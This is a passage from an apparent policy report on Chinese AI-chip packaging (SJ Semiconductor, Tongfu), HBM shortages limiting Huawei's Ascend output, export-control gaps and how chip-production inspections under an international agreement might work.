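张 identifies SJ Semiconductor as the main packager of Ascend chips and attributes about 74 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 to Huawei. CFi.CN's *盛合晶微切入AI芯片封测核心链 2.5D产能放量在即* (2026) gives almost the same share for an unnamed major customer, but for the first half of 2024. Whichever date is right, the customer must buy more than accelerator packaging, because the company's whole multi-chip business brought in only 44 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and 56 per cent in the first half of 2025. SJ Semiconductor also works for the chip designers Hygon and Cambricon, and Hygon bought shares when the company listed in Shanghai in April 2026.

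### How the capability grew

SMIC, China's leading foundry, and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor in 2014. The company started by adding solder bumps to finished wafers and raised money from China's state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, and the American company Qualcomm, according to UDN's *陸封測四哥盛合晶微上市 飆漲2.8倍 市值衝上6,583億元 超車長電*. It launched its 2.5D and 3D packaging brand in 2019.

SMIC sold its 56 per cent stake in SJ Semiconductor for $397 million in 2021. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the sale as a way to protect SJ Semiconductor from US restrictions, and that the two companies still work closely together. Chinese AI chip designers then looked for an alternative to CoWoS, and SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-chip packaging rose from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion yuan in 2024.

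Tongfu instead gained capacity through an acquisition. In 2016 AMD sold 85 per cent of its only two packaging plants, in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, to Tongfu's affiliates for about $371 million. The Big Fund supplied roughly three-quarters of the money. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) reports that American officials who screen foreign investment did not review the sale because packaging then looked like routine, low-value work.

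The sale included a permanent, irrevocable, royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology. The joint ventures can use the technology only at the two plants, but for any customer, and they would keep the licence even if AMD sold its remaining 15 per cent stake. In a passage about these plants, Tongfu's filing to the Chinese securities regulator names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer.

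That is suggestive, but no public filing that Wilcox reviewed shows Tongfu using AMD's technology for anyone else, and Tongfu has declined to say whether Penang packages Ascend chips. The licence also covers the simpler job of mounting dies on substrates, and AMD sends its own HBM accelerators to TSMC. So the venture probably taught Tongfu to package large processors well, but not to make anything like CoWoS. The US government would find it hard to punish Tongfu now, because AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025 and has no other supplier that could take on the work.

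### Why export controls reach packaging less than fabrication

Asia Times calls Chinese packaging relatively immune to American restrictions because China already has a large share of the market and sophisticated technology. No packaging tool gives governments as much control as advanced lithography machines do. Epoch AI thinks controls on those machines will probably keep SMIC at processes equivalent to 5–7 nanometres until at least 2030.

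Epoch AI reviewed the tools for solder-free hybrid bonding and found that American rules cover the machines that fill through-silicon vias with metal and some of those that etch them. But China can still import bonders, dicing machines, alignment equipment and inspection tools, mostly without restriction. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond dies to wafers, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

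BIS excludes Chinese firms from its list of approved packagers, but the exclusion mainly affects dies from foundries outside China. It does little to stop SJ Semiconductor from packaging dies that SMIC makes nearby.

### The parts inside Huawei's accelerators

Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each and 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. The dies and stacks together cover about 2,300 square millimetres, which would just fit on SJ Semiconductor's largest silicon interposer. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

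Huawei got the dies through intermediaries. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the alleged total at more than 2 million chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts it at more than 2.9 million dies, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. It also estimates that China acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. At eight stacks per package, the 13 million would supply about 1.6 million 910Cs.

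Monitoring TSMC's packaging lines would not have detected these dies, because they left TSMC without going through CoWoS. Also counting dies at the fab might have shown that they were missing. BIS wrote its foundry due diligence rule after the dies had left.

Huawei designed its 2026 chips around what China can make. The Ascend 950 has two smaller dies of about 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC's process produces too many defects for larger ones. Huawei sells two versions. The 950DT has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and suits generating text. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes per second and handles the earlier stage of reading the user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed.

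Huawei describes the memory in both versions as its own kind of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something closer to the low-power memory in phones, which the Chinese company CXMT makes in large quantities.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. The last column is in H100-equivalents. It counts each Ascend 950 as about half an H100, as Epoch AI does, and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's total to the 910C.

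| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably Chinese, and probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

### Memory, packaging or logic

Only 16 per cent of these units use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out during 2026 and concludes that HBM limits Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025, although they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million units in 2026 without more foreign memory. They allowed for slower memory in their forecast but considered it a poor substitute.

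Prices also suggest that HBM is in short supply. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a Reuters report that HBM on China's grey market costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. But the 950PR's price also rose by about a third during the year, so HBM can't be the only thing in short supply.

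Some Chinese analysts instead blame packaging capacity. Wilcox cites a securities industry report from March 2026 that named it as the binding constraint on AI chips. SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue grew by only 2.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, which could reflect either full packaging lines or a shortage of materials. The company reported tight supplies of the core materials for this work, a phrase that could cover HBM or substrates.

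Packaging is also unlikely to limit Huawei for long because few wafers are involved. If all 1.5 million units needed an interposer 50 millimetres on each side, large enough for a 910C, Huawei would need about 7,400 wafers a month, assuming 21 interposers per wafer and an 80 per cent yield. That is an overestimate, because the Ascend 950 is smaller. SJ Semiconductor's 16,000-wafer project would be more than enough on its own when complete, although some of that capacity is for phone chips.

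SMIC also appears to have enough capacity for Huawei. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 per cent yield. At the same defect density, about 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's dies would work, and Huawei would need roughly 3,600 wafers a month for all its 950s, or 6 per cent of that capacity. Smaller designers have a harder time because SMIC also serves phone makers. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* treats SMIC's capacity and yields as Cambricon's first obstacle and HBM as the next.

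The evidence is therefore strongest for HBM as the limit on Huawei's best chips in 2026, though it is unclear what limits the 950PR. Part of the HBM shortage could be a packaging problem, since memory makers have to stack and join the dies. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists HBM's three ingredients as memory dies, the base die and packaging. CXMT has started making HBM3E on a small scale, according to TrendForce. In Epoch AI's model, CXMT's HBM capacity rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, by which time weak logic dies would limit Huawei more than HBM.

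### Can packaging make up for older fabs?

William Reinsch argues in CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that China can use packaging to get around controls on fabrication, because a package of several less capable chips can match or beat the most advanced single chip. He points to a memory chip that YMTC made in 2022 by bonding wafers together, and to a Chinese cryptocurrency-mining chip that stacks logic on memory. Neither chip needed the large, hot logic dies of an AI accelerator. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, makes the same case at greater length. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two toolmakers that lose sales when controls tighten, funded that paper.

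Huawei's plans further support the argument. It intends the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that a phone chip made this way in 2026 has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 per cent less power.

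Epoch AI counters that Nvidia can do all of this too, and starts with silicon about twice as dense. Nvidia's Feynman should use stacked logic in 2028, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend. Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

Stacking also increases the losses from defects. At the defect rate of Epoch AI's phone chip, only 12 per cent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. If a plant bonded whole wafers together without selecting the good dies, about half of the two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the two-layer chips made from the large dies would. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones avoids the additional loss from stacking, though the plant would still throw away seven of every eight large dies.

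Packaging can clearly give Huawei a better chip than SMIC's process alone would allow, and SMIC seems to have wafers to spare for it. Packaging is much less likely to close the gap with Nvidia. Huawei would also need more memory to use the extra logic fully, and packaging logic dies together doesn't provide it.

### Estimating Chinese output from outside

If China stayed out of an agreement, other governments would have to estimate its AI chip output. Memory is scarcer than packaging capacity in China, so the capacity of SJ Semiconductor's packaging lines would be a poor guide to that output. Epoch AI instead counts the memory China gets from each source.

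For the stockpile, it starts with 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes and assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts the memory in the Ascend chips that Huawei had already made, allowing for the stacks lost in failed packages:

remaining chips = *Y* × (166 million − 97 million / *Y*) / 128

*Y* is the packaging yield, 97 million is the memory in working chips, and each 910C has 128 gigabytes. The answer depends heavily on *Y*.

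| Packaging yield | 910Cs the remaining stock could supply |
|---|---|
| 70% | 150,000 |
| 80% (Epoch AI's assumption) | 280,000 |
| 90% | 410,000 |

Epoch AI adds about 150,000 chips to account for memory smuggled in 2025, a figure it calls highly speculative. It assumed that unusual jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors came from sales to China. Patel and colleagues allege that some of this memory entered China attached to chips that didn't work. If so, even an honest count of packages outside China could have recorded these as ordinary chips.

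The 950PR is even harder to check, because it probably uses memory that also goes into phones and laptops. Epoch AI's figure of 750,000 comes from press reports of Huawei's plans, so about half of Epoch AI's unit count has no independent check based on memory.

SJ Semiconductor is now listed, so its accounts offer a partial check on production estimates. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at almost double the previous year's 800,000 units, yet SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue barely grew in the first half of the year. Perhaps most of the increase came later in the year, the 950 costs less to package, or another firm does some of the packaging. Epoch AI's estimate may also be too high.

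Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's output is only 6 per cent of Nvidia's, which is enough to show that China is far behind. But 6 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would be about 1.4 million, half a million more than the central estimate for Huawei, so other governments could not rule out a large hidden data centre in China. Members of such an agreement could set their own limits high enough to allow for this error, and revise them as Chinese memory production grew.

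### What each side would learn from inspections

If China joined, it would expect access to TSMC's lines in return for letting foreigners into SJ Semiconductor's, and each government would learn different things from this.

American inspectors in Jiangyin would learn the plant's yield, and from it how many Ascend chips China has. They would see which foreign tools the plant relies on and how well Chinese replacements work, so Washington would know where new export controls would do the most damage. They would also see foreign memory, including any that was smuggled. Samsung's delivery records wouldn't list smuggled stacks as going to China, so the plant's material balance would show more stacks arriving than the suppliers had reported. Beijing might accept inspections only if the agreement protected companies that declared such stocks at the outset.

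Chinese inspectors in Taiwan would have more to learn about engineering, such as how TSMC makes bridge packages in volume, which SJ Semiconductor can't yet do. Limits on inspectors' access would protect most trade secrets in both countries.

China would also need a much more accurate count than the United States would. A 1 per cent error in counting Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of Huawei's output, and a 4 per cent error would exceed all of it. With equal access to plants, China would therefore be less certain about American chips than the United States would be about Chinese ones, unless inspectors checked TSMC's lines more often or tracked each package.

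The records would be less independent in China than in Taiwan. The Big Fund has invested in CXMT and SJ Semiconductor and paid for most of Tongfu's purchase from AMD. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building lines to stack CXMT's memory dies, so the same company could both make the HBM and package it with logic. Huawei wants to control logic, memory and packaging itself, and one company would then hold all the records. The United States would have good reason to ask for its own counts at CXMT and at any plant that stacks memory.

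It would also have to ask for access to SMIC, because a count based on HBM would probably miss the 950PR, which accounts for more than 40 per cent of the computing power that Huawei makes in 2026. In exchange, China could ask for access to Samsung's fab in South Korea, which makes Nvidia's Groq chips, since the HBM count would miss those too.
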